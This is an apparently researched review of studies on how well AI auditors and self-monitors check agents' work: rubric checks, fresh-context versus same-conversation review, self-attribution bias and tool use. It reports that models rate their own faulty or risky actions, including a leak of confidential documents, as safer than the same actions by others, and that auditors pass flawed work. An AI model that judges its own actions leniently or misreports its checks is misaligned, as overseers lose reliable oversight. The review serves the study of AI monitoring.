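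Smaller portions of text helped. In a second test, four models scored only the step or passage that contained the fault. For trajectories, they also saw the steps before it. The reasoning results below use the same 140 pairs:

| Auditor | Reasoning, whole | Reasoning, one step | Report, whole | Report, one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
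| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

Developers should expect a smaller gain, because the researchers already knew which step to show. Someone auditing a new trajectory would have to run the auditor on every step, and it could raise a false alarm on any step that was sound. The auditors also recognised shallow reflection and drift from the topic more readily when they saw the whole text.

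The researchers also had auditors compare the two versions side by side, in both orders, since auditors may favour whichever comes first. Among the commercial models, side-by-side comparison with reasoning written out before the answer gave the highest accuracies, but it cost more. Accuracy fell, especially for trajectories, when the original had to beat four to seven faulty versions, partly because it had to beat all of them instead of one. Someone who has only a single report, with no clean version of it, can't use side-by-side comparison.

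### One stated requirement at a time

Auditors look much better when someone tells them exactly what to look for. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 rubric items. For each item, an auditor decided whether one piece of work met one requirement. Of these items, 1,615 concerned research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens (the word pieces that models read), and 843 concerned the trajectories of coding agents, which averaged 49,400 tokens.

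The faults were mistakes the agents had made themselves, not planted ones. The researchers first removed requirements that were ambiguous, subjective or dependent on outside information. Two groups of people then labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.808), and the researchers settled the disagreements.

They scored the auditors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met requirements that the auditor passes and the share of unmet ones that it fails. Guessing gives 50%, and so does passing everything. Of 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding, with 89.4%. The human groups averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding against the final labels, so the best models were about as accurate as the people who helped create those labels. The coding ranking is somewhat uncertain because half of each score depends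 on only 145 unmet requirements, out of 843 in total.

The remaining errors were mostly of two kinds. Sometimes an auditor treated partial evidence as enough. For example, one report was required to use only information from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it because the introduction of that period appeared in the report, and overlooked older material in the text. In other cases, an auditor added its own condition. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, failed an answer that described a safeguard correctly but did not call it necessary.

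Peng and colleagues also tried three common adjustments with six models on a fifth of the items. That sample had so few unmet coding requirements that a change of a few points on them could be noise.

Prompt wording had large effects on coding but smaller ones on reports. Telling models to pass work only if it met the requirement explicitly and completely raised coding scores by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. On reports, neither this instruction nor a more flexible one changed any model's score by more than 4 points. The researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. But Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six on coding, and its score changed more than GPT-OSS-120B's, so developers should test wording on strong models too.

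Checking several requirements in one call saves money because the auditor reads the text only once. On reports, models lost at most 6.5 points this way, and a few improved slightly. The losses were much larger on coding trajectories, where Kimi K2.6 lost 20.0 points with two requirements per call and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 with five. In these trajectories, the evidence for each requirement is scattered through a long record, and the auditor has to search for all of it at once.

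Majority voting runs the same auditor several times on the same item and takes the most common answer. If a single run is right with probability p, and the runs are independent, three votes are right with probability

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.7 this gives 0.784, so voting helps. For p = 0.3 it gives 0.216, so voting makes a likely error more likely. Most of the gains in the experiment came within three to five votes. With five votes, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 4.3 points on coding and Kimi K2.6 gained 3.0, while gains on reports were about a point or less. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding items, and it scored 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one. Combining votes from different models is different from repeating one model's vote, since the strongest auditors here mostly failed on different items.

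### The same auditor on three tests

Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, took all three tests:

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues, support, kappa | 0.615 | 0.590 |
| *Time to REFLECT*, reasoning | 24.1% | 45.7% |
| *Time to REFLECT*, tool use | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| *Time to REFLECT*, reports | 32.5% | 46.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, reports | 94.7% | 88.9% |
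| Peng and colleagues, coding | 86.5% | 77.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the better auditor when it checks a stated requirement, but the worse one when it has to lower the score of a report with an unnamed fault. The instructions probably explain much of the gap between 94.7% and 32.5%. A rubric item directs the auditor to one feature of the text. In *Time to REFLECT*, an auditor of a whole trajectory rates broad qualities such as coherence and information density, and a single altered fact may not lower a score from 4 to 3. When the score stays the same, the result is a tie, which counts as a failure.

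An auditor can also score well on rubric items and still pass false claims. If a rubric requires the enrolment figure, a report that gives 312 patients meets the requirement even if the cited paper has a different number. In the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, auditors of reports received the question and the answer but not the cited pages, so even the items labelled "facts" test what the report contains, not whether its sources support it. Auditors saw the underlying evidence only in the coding trajectories, which include the tools' outputs.

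Researchers who plant faults know what is wrong and where, so the labels are hard to dispute. But they also choose how common each type of fault is. *Time to REFLECT* has about 30 pairs for most types, while a real agent might often omit evidence and rarely choose the wrong tool. An auditor's average score on planted faults therefore can't be read as the share of real faults it would catch. The edited claims in the citation test have the same limitation.

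Human labels can cover the faults agents actually make, but they are only as accurate as the people who assign them. Checking whether a specialised claim is true is much harder than checking whether a report mentions something. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues gave specialists with PhD-level training claims from research reports, including some whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Working without assistance, the specialists were right on only 60.8% of those. Huang and colleagues' own automated checker came close to the maximum score on other datasets, and the researchers attribute most of the remaining disagreements to differences in how people had labelled the claims.

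## Does an auditor judge better in a fresh context than in the one that produced the work?

In the tests so far, the auditor received other people's or other models' work in a new prompt. But agents often check their own work in the same conversation where they produced it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through the command line. The agents checked nearly every finished solution, but on average they detected only 61% of the wrong ones. When a check found no error, the solution was correct only about half the time.

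Those agents could run code, so they did more than reread their answers. The best experiment on models rating their own latest output provides fairly clear evidence that they catch more errors in a fresh context. The advantage is uncertain for reviews of whole documents, and an auditor without the conversation can also lack the requirements it needs.

### How an isolated subagent works

Suppose the research agent has finished its report on the drug trial and calls a subagent to check it. The agent writes a brief, such as "check every figure in this report against its source", and attaches the report. The software starts a new session whose context contains the brief, the report and any standing instructions from the developer. If the subagent has tools, it can fetch more information.

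The subagent can't see the rest of the original conversation, including the user's messages, unless someone copies it in. It may take many steps, but the research agent receives only the final report.

A subagent with a fresh context often runs on the same model as the agent it audits, so it has the same gaps in its knowledge. *QED* (2026) reports this problem in a system that writes mathematical proofs. Its developers first used one model to write and check proofs in separate calls, and the checker still often missed subtle flaws. This evidence comes from the developers' experience, not a controlled test.

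Handing the work to a second model can also go wrong. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that nobody should trust a second model's review unless the system can show that the model received the complete material, gave a usable response and was independent. The study found three ways its own software could count a failed review as a success.

### Why a shared conversation might hurt

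One proposed reason for using a fresh context is that an agent may keep its later text consistent with what it has already written, such as a claim that 312 patients enrolled. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a system of cooperating agents, gives a similar reason for its separate fact checkers, stating that an auditor that inherits the whole trajectory is "easily anchored by the same assumptions". Another proposed reason is that a model may go easier on text that it recognises as its own. A long working session also fills the context with plans and drafts, which could lead the auditor to miss facts, since models can overlook those in the middle of a long text.

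*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper, expresses the cost of shared mistakes as

q_eff = q(1 − ρ)

Here q is the auditor's nominal recall, and ρ measures how much its failures overlap with those of the model that produced the work. With invented numbers, an auditor with a nominal recall of 80% has an effective recall of 40% if ρ is 0.5, and 64% if ρ is 0.2. The paper assumes, as a hypothesis, that ρ is smaller in a fresh context. A fresh context adds no facts, so any gain must come from how the model processes the same material. The paper proposes testing this by running the same auditing prompt on the same outputs in both contexts.

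Some experiments come close to that test. Most of them vary who appears to have written the text, which gives evidence about the combined effect of commitment and recognition. There is less evidence about the effect of length, and the main test used transcripts no longer than about 11,000 words.

### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models respond differently to the same error in their own text and in a user's. Suppose the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. In one condition, the wrong answer was part of the user's message. In the other, Tsui inserted it at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue writing. The question and the error were identical. He defines the blind spot as

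1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's turn)

where P is the share of problems on which the model still reaches the right final answer. A blind spot of 0 means that the position of the error makes no difference. At 1, the model corrects some errors in the user's message but none of the same errors in its own reply.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source non-reasoning models, which don't write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the same models corrected the same errors in the other position. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 also showed the blind spot, at 52.5% and 41.4% respectively.

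Tsui traces the problem to training data. The usual datasets of model answers contain almost no examples of a mistake followed by its correction. On one set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 97.1%. Tsui trained it further on 5,306 examples that included corrections. It then reached the right answer after 55.6% of the errors in the user's turn and 36.3% of those in its own, a blind spot of 34.7%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Reasoning models, whose training data is full of corrections, had a small or negative blind spot.

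He also measured how the internal activity of two small models differed between errors in the model's own turn and errors in the user's. When he shifted the activity towards the pattern for user errors, the models corrected more of their own. Adding "Wait" worked almost entirely without such a shift, so at least two mechanisms seem to be involved.

The 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui planted, partly so that he could pick ones the models were able to correct, so it doesn't measure how many of their own mistakes models overlook. When he moved errors that models had made themselves into a user's message, the models caught more of them, but still only 4.3% to 10.8%.

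The test also differs from an audit because nobody asked the models to check anything. A request to check might work as a cue, like "Wait", in which case a self-check in the same conversation would go better than the blind spot suggests. Tsui's design doesn't settle this. It also can't separate the effect of authorship from that of position in the conversation, as he acknowledges, because the two always changed together.

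### Self-attribution bias

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for verdicts, given as ratings on numerical scales, on actions that included code patches, email handling and other computer tasks. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and were released in 2024 and 2025. The researchers define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

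The same action could appear in three places. In the baseline, the user gave the action in the first message of a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the previous-turn format, the action was in the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

For code, Khullar and colleagues could compare the ratings with a known answer, because each patch either passed the project's tests or failed them. These are the results for models that rated their own patches:

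| Where the patch appears | AUROC |
|---|---|
| User's message in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| Model's previous turn | 0.92 |
| Same turn as the rating | 0.89 |

The baseline therefore ranks a faulty patch above a working one about 1 time in 100, compared with 8 times for the previous turn and 11 for the same turn. These figures are for patches by GPT-5, not an average over all ten models. The errors increased mainly because the faulty patches got higher ratings. The ratings of the working patches changed less, so the two groups became harder to tell apart.

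The other tasks had no such answer key, but some of the shifts were large. In one setting, auditors were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented it as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 when the leak was its own action. Some ratings moved sharply the other way, but 5 to 10 times less often.

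Just telling a model that it wrote the patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues kept the patch in a user's message and said that the model had written it, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. For any one model, the average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. This is probably because the patch still came from the user, and the conversation contained no earlier turn in which the model produced it. A developer therefore gains little by telling an agent to pretend that someone else wrote its work if the work stays in the agent's own turn.

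The bias was strongest when a model rated what it had just produced. When Khullar and colleagues placed one model's patches in another model's turn, as if the second model had written them, the inflated ratings often disappeared. The model also rated its own patches fairly when they appeared in a user's message, so the bias seems to depend on both who wrote the patch and whose turn it appears in. The model could see what was wrong with its own code, because it separated its good and bad patches almost perfectly in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models in some way recognise their own answers, but they did not establish how.

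This can mislead developers who test a self-monitor, a model that watches its own actions for errors or risks. They usually measure how well the monitor rates a fixed set of examples, often produced by other models or by people. The previous-turn and same-turn formats both had an AUROC of 0.99 on fixed patches, but only 0.92 and 0.89 on the model's own new patches. If a developer uses the fixed set to choose a threshold and blocks every patch that scores below 5, some faulty patches that would have scored 4 in the fixed set will score 6 in use and go through. To find this out in advance, the developer has to test the monitor on actions the model produces itself.

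Fixed examples don't always hide the bias, since ratings still shifted noticeably in 200 computer-use scenarios that the models had not produced. Claude Sonnet 4 also did not consistently improve when it had more room to think. Tsui's reasoning models had small blind spots, but their task was different. They had to notice an error and continue to the right answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to rate an action it had already completed.

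Khullar and colleagues tested only short conversations, not agents that work for hundreds of steps, where the action under review may be far back in the conversation or appear only in a summary. Within that limit, their experiment is the best evidence for isolation because it changed the position of the action but kept the action the same.

But removing the bias doesn't make a model a good auditor. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, finished code to judge without naming its author. Half of the code was wrong, and the verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Every model rejected wrong code at most 15 percentage points more often than correct code.

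The contrast with the AUROC of 0.99 probably comes from the choice of code. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, an agent had submitted each wrong implementation as finished, and each was paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same agent. Such errors are harder to spot than those in an ordinary mix of good and bad patches. So a fresh context may restore the accuracy a model loses when it rates its own work, but the model may still judge difficult errors poorly.

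### Reviews of whole documents

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested complete reviews instead of single ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each one then received five planted errors, 150 in total. In one script, for example, a protocol created by Anthropic became OpenAI's. The same model reviewed every artifact under four arrangements, with three runs of each, and a program matched its findings to the planted errors by location and keywords. The revised version of the paper gives these results:

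| What the auditor received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh context, artifact only | 28.6% |
| Production history, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh context, artifact and original prompt | 23.8% |
| Production history, second review after seeing the first | 21.7% |

The first version claimed that the fresh context beat all three alternatives, but its significance tests used only the first run. When Song tests across runs, only the advantage over the second same-session review remains significant (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons).

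Song also excluded one run because he could not be sure where its records came from. Only the score for a single same-session review changed between the versions, from 24.6% to 27.1%, so the excluded run was probably one of the three behind that score. If so, its F1 was about 19.6%. Leaving it out reduced the fresh context's lead over a single same-session review from 4 points to 1.5.

The "same-session" reviews did not take place in the original sessions. Song ran every review through the Agent tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, which starts each subagent with an empty context. The production history therefore had to be added to the new session, and the paper does not explain how. If it was pasted in, the auditor read it in a user's message, which the results from Khullar and colleagues suggest would remove much of the bias. The errors were also planted after the model had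 finished, so they were not its own mistakes. The small gap between 28.6% and 27.1% is therefore weak evidence about how well an agent checks what it has just written when it continues in the same conversation.

Language also complicates the comparison, because the reviews with the production history were in Korean and those in a fresh context were in English. Claude may review better in English, but the matching program compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some correct findings written in English. Song accepts that the net effect could favor either set of reviews.

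Repetition could explain even the robust result. The fresh auditor reviewed the artifact once, while the auditor it beat was reviewing it for the second time and could see its first review. That auditor's lower score may come from the shared history, the repetition or both.

### More rounds in fresh contexts

Song's follow-up experiment suggests that repetition is a plausible explanation. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) reused the 30 artifacts and 150 errors but ran every review in a fresh session with a Korean prompt. The baseline was a single review of the artifact. In the other conditions, a new session reviewed the artifact a second time, given either the first auditor's questions, those questions with answers from a separate session that played the author, or nothing else.

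| Reviews | Recall | False alarms per artifact | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 52.9% | 5.2 | 0.376 |
| Second round with questions | 59.1% | 9.2 | 0.293 |
| Second round with questions and answers | 60.7% | 8.5 | 0.303 |
| Second round with the artifact only | 62.0% | 9.7 | 0.263 |

(The baseline beats the 28.6% of the first experiment because Song improved the matching program, which shows how much these scores depend on it.)

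A second round found a few more real errors but also produced many more false positives. Song's explanation is that the first review catches the easy errors, so an auditor that has to produce new findings starts to speculate. In a pilot, he also noticed that auditors who saw the questions and answers began to criticise the answers. In one case, 3 of 4 new findings were about what the "author" had said, not about the artifact. Telling the auditors to ignore the exchange helped only slightly.

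The scoring exaggerates the loss. Song pooled the findings from both rounds and counted repeats against precision, even when they were correct. Without the repeats, his averages imply an F1 of about 0.41 for one review and 0.35 to 0.37 for two rounds. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, but a developer who has time to discard false alarms may prefer the extra recall from a second round.

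Running separate reviews side by side did slightly better. When Song kept only the findings that at least two of three independent reviews shared, F1 reached 0.393, compared with 0.376 for one review, but this took three times the work. A much smaller trial on a personal blog, Goussev & Co.'s *Five verifier agents found nothing one agent missed* (2026), split one checklist among five isolated auditors. They found the same nine planted defects as a single auditor with the whole list and used 1.94 times as many tokens. The trial was one run on a small set of files, so it shows little more than that extra auditors can be wasted on an easy job.

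The follow-up opens with the earlier paper's original claims, including the 24.6% and a p-value of 0.008 for the comparison with a single self-review. The earlier paper's revision has since withdrawn the claim that this comparison is robust. The follow-up's description of context separation as "necessary and sufficient" therefore has no good support, and the new experiment can't provide it because every review took place in a fresh session. The follow-up's findings about the number of rounds don't depend on the old figures.

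### What an isolated auditor can miss

Suppose the user told the research agent early in the conversation to leave out trials paid for by the drug's maker, but the agent included one by mistake. An isolated auditor that receives only the report and the cited papers could confirm every figure and pass the report, because it never saw the instruction.

Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured how much a fresh context matters. In this workflow, which Google has turned into a plugin, an "elephant" agent develops a software design with a person over a long conversation, and "goldfish" agents then read the finished document in new sessions. Farrag took 47 public design documents and had an agent plant nine defects in each. Three were omissions of decisions the developer had made. Three contradicted requirements that appeared only in the conversation,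 such as a document that let chat commands expire after five minutes when the developer had asked for 60 seconds. The last three could be seen from the document alone, such as a claim of ten events above a list of twelve.

Another session wrote a conversation to match each document. Two auditors then reviewed the design. Both used the same Claude Opus model and the same request, and both started in a fresh session. One also received the conversation, presented as its own earlier exchange. Each reviewed every document three times:

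| Planted defect | Found with conversation | Found without |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| Conflict with a requirement in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Defect visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |

Farrag discarded any conflict that an auditor could detect from the document alone, so the 0.2% figure confirms that this filter worked. The omissions are more informative because he did not filter them this way. An auditor can sometimes infer an omission from the rest of the document, for example when it requires logging but never explains how to keep tests from writing to disk. Without the conversation, the auditor found many omissions from such clues, but it missed 43 of the 141 in all three of its reviews.

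Adding more isolated auditors did not make up for the missing conversation. Google's plugin, which runs five stages of review, found 53.9% of the omissions and 1.4% of the conflicts when it had only the document. It took about 9 minutes per document, compared with 1.8 minutes for a single auditor.

The conversation did not make the auditor noticeably worse at finding defects in the document. After a correction for grading errors, the difference was 0.6 percentage points, and the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 2.9. Longer conversations don't seem to have done much harm either. When Farrag stretched the conversations for 15 documents from about 2,000 words to about 10,000 or 11,000, the auditor still found 92% of the omissions and 90% of the visible defects. Real working sessions can be several times longer, though. The scripted conversations also stated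 each decision once and clearly, while people change their minds and don't withdraw their old instructions.

Both auditors were isolated in the sense that matters for self-attribution bias, so this result is not evidence against that kind of isolation. Neither had written the design, and the conversation was a script that the auditor had only been told was its own. Khullar and colleagues found little bias when authorship was merely stated, which fits Farrag's result. Together, the two experiments suggest that the risk lies in asking a model to judge what it has just produced in its own turn, not in letting it read the requirements. A fresh session that receives the requirements as text could avoid the bias and still catch the conflict over the 60 seconds. Neither experiment directly compared that arrangement with an agent that continues in its own conversation, which Farrag names as the missing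 comparison.

Missing knowledge is also a problem in code review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of agents that look for bugs in code changes, found that in many failures the agent needed information from outside the changed lines, such as how the rest of the program worked or the requirements of an outside library. The agent opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

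### When the producer writes the brief

When an agent calls a subagent to check its work, it usually chooses what goes into the subagent's fresh context, so it can pass on its own mistakes. If the research agent writes "I have confirmed the enrolment of 312, please check the remaining figures", the subagent starts with the conclusion it should be testing. The agent can also pass on a faulty version of the task. If it has forgotten the rule about trials paid for by the drug's maker, it will leave that rule out of its summary of the requirements. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because an agent that misread the paper will repeat the misreading when it describes the paper to the subagent.

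Neither Song nor Farrag tested a brief written by the agent that produced the work, so the size of its effect is unknown, but there is reason to expect one because auditors rely on what they receive. In one task from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Claude Opus 5 took the faulty line of code as its standard of correctness and searched the rest of the file for code that differed from it.

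The wording of a brief may also matter more than the ratings of code patches suggest. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models an argument against an answer they had given. The prompt either gave no source for the argument or told the model that it had produced the argument itself in an earlier session. On average, the models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when told the argument was their own. Stated authorship had little effect in the experiment by Khullar and colleagues, perhaps because rating a patch is a different task from defending an answer. But a brief that tells the subagent what "you" concluded earlier is more like the arguments in *Who Flips?* than like a patch labeled with its author.

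In Song's experiment, a fresh auditor that received the original prompt scored lower than one that didn't, 23.8% against 28.6%. That difference is not robust across runs, and the prompt states the task rather than giving the producer's account of its own work. The result is a poor reason to withhold the requirements from an auditor, given how much they helped in Farrag's test.

A developer can take most of these choices away from the producing agent. The developer writes the brief in advance, and the software attaches the user's messages and the complete report, without the agent's claims about what it has checked. If the conversation is too long to send, a record of the decisions could replace it. Farrag suggests such a record but leaves open how accurate it would be after the requirements change. If the producing agent wrote this record, the original problem would return, so a person or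 a separate session should write it from the full conversation.

The brief also determines how much the auditor tries to do. *Apodex 1.1* argues that independence alone is not enough, because an auditor that solves the whole problem again can add a second chain of errors. Its auditors receive one claim and try to refute it, for example by checking a date or looking for a counterexample. *VeriHarness* (2026) similarly explains that a model can usefully audit its own work in a separate context because it can focus on one claim, look up the evidence for it and compare the different answers from several attempts. These are the developers' explanations, and neither isolates the effect of the context.

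*VeriHarness* also points out that with a narrow brief, an error the model is prone to will go undetected if nobody asks about the claim that contains it. The producing agent is a poor choice to select the claims because it will tend to list the ones it already doubts, and it may have no doubts about the 312 patients. In the citation test by Leung and colleagues, a program extracted the claims from the finished text, so the choice did not depend on what the writer thought needed checking.

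## How much do tools improve an auditor's verdicts?

Even with a fresh context and a good brief, an auditor starts with only the material that someone attached. If nobody attached the paper on the drug trial, the auditor has to fetch it. In one broad comparison, tools raised the F1 scores of two models by about 13 points each. Tools helped most where the auditor would otherwise have lacked the deciding fact, but they made verdicts slightly worse on some easier tasks.

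### The checking loop

A tool-using auditor works in a loop. It chooses a check, sees the result, adds it to its record, and then either chooses another check or gives a verdict. You and colleagues write this loop as

a_t ~ π(· | s_t)

o_t = Ω(a_t)

s_(t+1) = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)

ŷ = g(s_T)

The record at step t is s_t, and the first record, s_0, holds the audited work and whatever came with it. The auditor uses the policy π to choose its next action, a_t, from the record so far. The sign ~ means "drawn from" and is used because a language model may choose differently on another run. Ω is whatever responds to the action, such as a search engine or a file system, and o_t is the result it returns. The update u adds that result to the record. When the checks end, at step T, the rule g turns the final record into the verdict ŷ.

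Suppose the auditor receives the report that gives the trial's enrolment as 312 patients. It first opens the cited paper and gets a page of text that gives the enrolment as 213, which it adds to its record. It could now return "unsupported", or it could look up the trial's registry entry to find out whether the claim is true anyway. The developer can fix the number of checks in advance or let the auditor decide when it has seen enough. With no checks, T is 0 and the verdict depends only on s_0, as it does for a fixed-context auditor.

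An error can occur at any step. The auditor might open the wrong paper (π), the website might return an error page (Ω), the auditor might mistake the number screened for the number enrolled (u), or it might read 213 correctly and still pass the claim (g).

The formulas also cover panels of models that only critique each other, but those don't count as tool-using here.

### What the tools can show

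You et al. classified the tools used by a sample of 34 published auditors. Half ran code, 13 searched the web, and 8 searched a fixed collection, such as a set of legal documents. Seven used a separate vision model to examine images, and 5 used a solver, a program that solves mathematical or logical problems exactly. Only 2 operated other software through its screen, as a person would.

These tools give different kinds of evidence. A search can find a fact that nobody supplied, but the auditor has to judge which results to trust. Opening a named file or page is more direct, because the auditor already knows where to look. When the auditor runs a program, a failed test is good evidence of a fault if the test is correct, but a pass covers only the inputs the auditor tried. Querying a system shows its present state, such as the rows in a database, but not always how it reached that state.

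In a 2025 paper, Zhuge and colleagues had an agent with tools evaluate other agents, and named the approach "Agent-as-a-Judge". Their auditor could store its findings for later steps. According to You and colleagues, tests of the system's separate parts suggested that this memory helped little and could carry mistakes forward. Early studies of auditors with tools compared them with human judges on small datasets, mostly of code, so their results are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

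### The same auditor with and without tools

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested auditors on a wider range of work. They collected 516 trajectories from agents that had attempted 155 tasks in three domains:

- In search, commercial research agents answered questions such as which films opened on the same day in China and the United States.
- In data systems, agents reorganised files or changed records in a database.
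- In graphical interfaces, agents edited presentations, text documents and spreadsheets by clicking and typing.

For the last two domains, a program replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state of the files, database or screen, which an auditor with tools could then inspect. In the search domain, the auditor with tools could open web pages in a browser. An auditor without tools had to decide from the task and the agent's trajectory or answer alone.

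In one task, an agent had to move an image to the right side of a slide. The trajectory printed in the paper is a list of clicks and drags at screen coordinates. It shows that the agent dragged something to the right, but not whether that was the image. The auditor with tools checked the slide and found the image's left edge at position 930, to the right of the slide's centre at about 834.

Shi and colleagues tested thirteen models as auditors without tools. Because of the cost, they ran only two with tools on the whole benchmark: GPT-5-mini at its low reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over three runs, first without tools and then with them. The last column gives the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, the best auditor without tools.

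| Work audited | Trajectories | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search (many items) | 27 | 60.8 → 65.9 | 63.7 → 72.5 | 72.7 |
| Deep search (several steps) | 156 | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 | 81.3 |
| Files | 129 | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 | 75.7 |
| Databases | 100 | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Presentations | 42 | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 | 76.1 |
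| Text documents | 24 | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 | 72.1 |
| Spreadsheets | 38 | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 | 74.3 |
| Average | | 59.0 → 72.4 | 64.5 → 77.3 | 75.1 |

Both models improved on every kind of work. With tools, GPT-5-mini still did worse than Gemini 3 Pro without them. DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools did better than Gemini 3 Pro on average, but slightly worse on wide search, files and databases, and its lead comes almost entirely from the three kinds of office document. The table therefore doesn't support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that their tool-using auditors consistently beat the strongest models without tools.

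The average also gives those documents a lot of weight because it counts all seven rows equally, and office work accounts for three of them but only a fifth of the trajectories. Weighting each row by its number of trajectories would reduce GPT-5-mini's gain from 13.4 points to about 9.5, while DeepSeek-V3.2's would stay close to 13.

Four more models took a shorter test on wide search, files and presentations. Tools raised 11 of the 12 scores. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on files, which fell from 69.8 to 62.7, so access to a file system doesn't guarantee a better verdict about the files.

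The gains are less certain for the smaller sets. Shi and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals from three runs on the same tasks, so the intervals measure how much an auditor varies from run to run, not how it would do on a new set of presentations.

### Misses and false alarms

An auditor that passes nearly everything can get a high F1 here, as in the citation test by Leung and colleagues. The published error rates imply that an auditor that passed all the work would average about 67, higher than both models without tools. On deep search it would score about 80. Eight of the thirteen auditors without tools scored between 80 and 82 there, so they may have done little more than accept most of what they read.

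The miss and false-alarm rates are more informative. In each cell, the rate without tools comes first:

| Work audited | GPT-5-mini, misses | GPT-5-mini, false alarms | DeepSeek-V3.2, misses | DeepSeek-V3.2, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 40% → 18% | 37% → 41% | 44% → 41% | 30% → 17% |
| Deep search | 39% → 37% | 38% → 28% | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% |
| Files | 42% → 38% | 34% → 25% | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
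| Databases | 46% → 35% | 26% → 29% | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
| Presentations | 14% → 16% | 67% → 29% | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
| Text documents | 39% → 28% | 56% → 28% | 39% → 28% | 25% → 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 37% → 9% | 35% → 25% | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

Averaged over the seven rows, the tools raised recall minus the false-alarm rate, the measure Mohammadi used, from 21 to 45 out of a possible 100 for GPT-5-mini and from 29 to 50 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The tools helped more by this measure than by F1, but both auditors were still far from reliable.

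Much of DeepSeek-V3.2's improvement came from fewer false alarms. With tools, it accepted far more of the sound work, but it still passed 49% of the failed file tasks and 57% of the failed database tasks. On deep search, it missed more failures than it did without tools. The tools would therefore help a developer who wants to stop rejecting good work much more than one who relies on the auditor to catch failures.

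Shi and colleagues examined why DeepSeek-V3.2 went wrong when it had tools. It seldom called the wrong tool. In every kind of work, between 78% and 100% of its errors came from misreading what a tool returned or from reasoning badly about evidence it had read correctly. (The office documents produced only a few errors each, so the percentages for them are rough.)

In one case, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each pair behind. The auditor compared every file, found all seven pairs, and saw that one copy of each had not been moved. It considered the reading of the task that made this a failure, but decided that the agent's interpretation was "defensible" and passed the work. More access would not have changed that verdict, because the auditor already had the fact it needed.

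### What changed besides the tools

The tool-using auditors also had more evidence. An auditor without tools never saw the final slide or the cited web page, and for search tasks it was told to judge claims from its own knowledge. The gain therefore combines the effect of new information with the effect of letting the auditor choose what to look at. An experimenter could separate the two by giving the auditor without tools the pages and files that the tool-using one had opened, but AJ-Bench has no such condition. If the auditor without tools did equally well with that evidence, a developer could attach it in advance and skip the tool-use loop.

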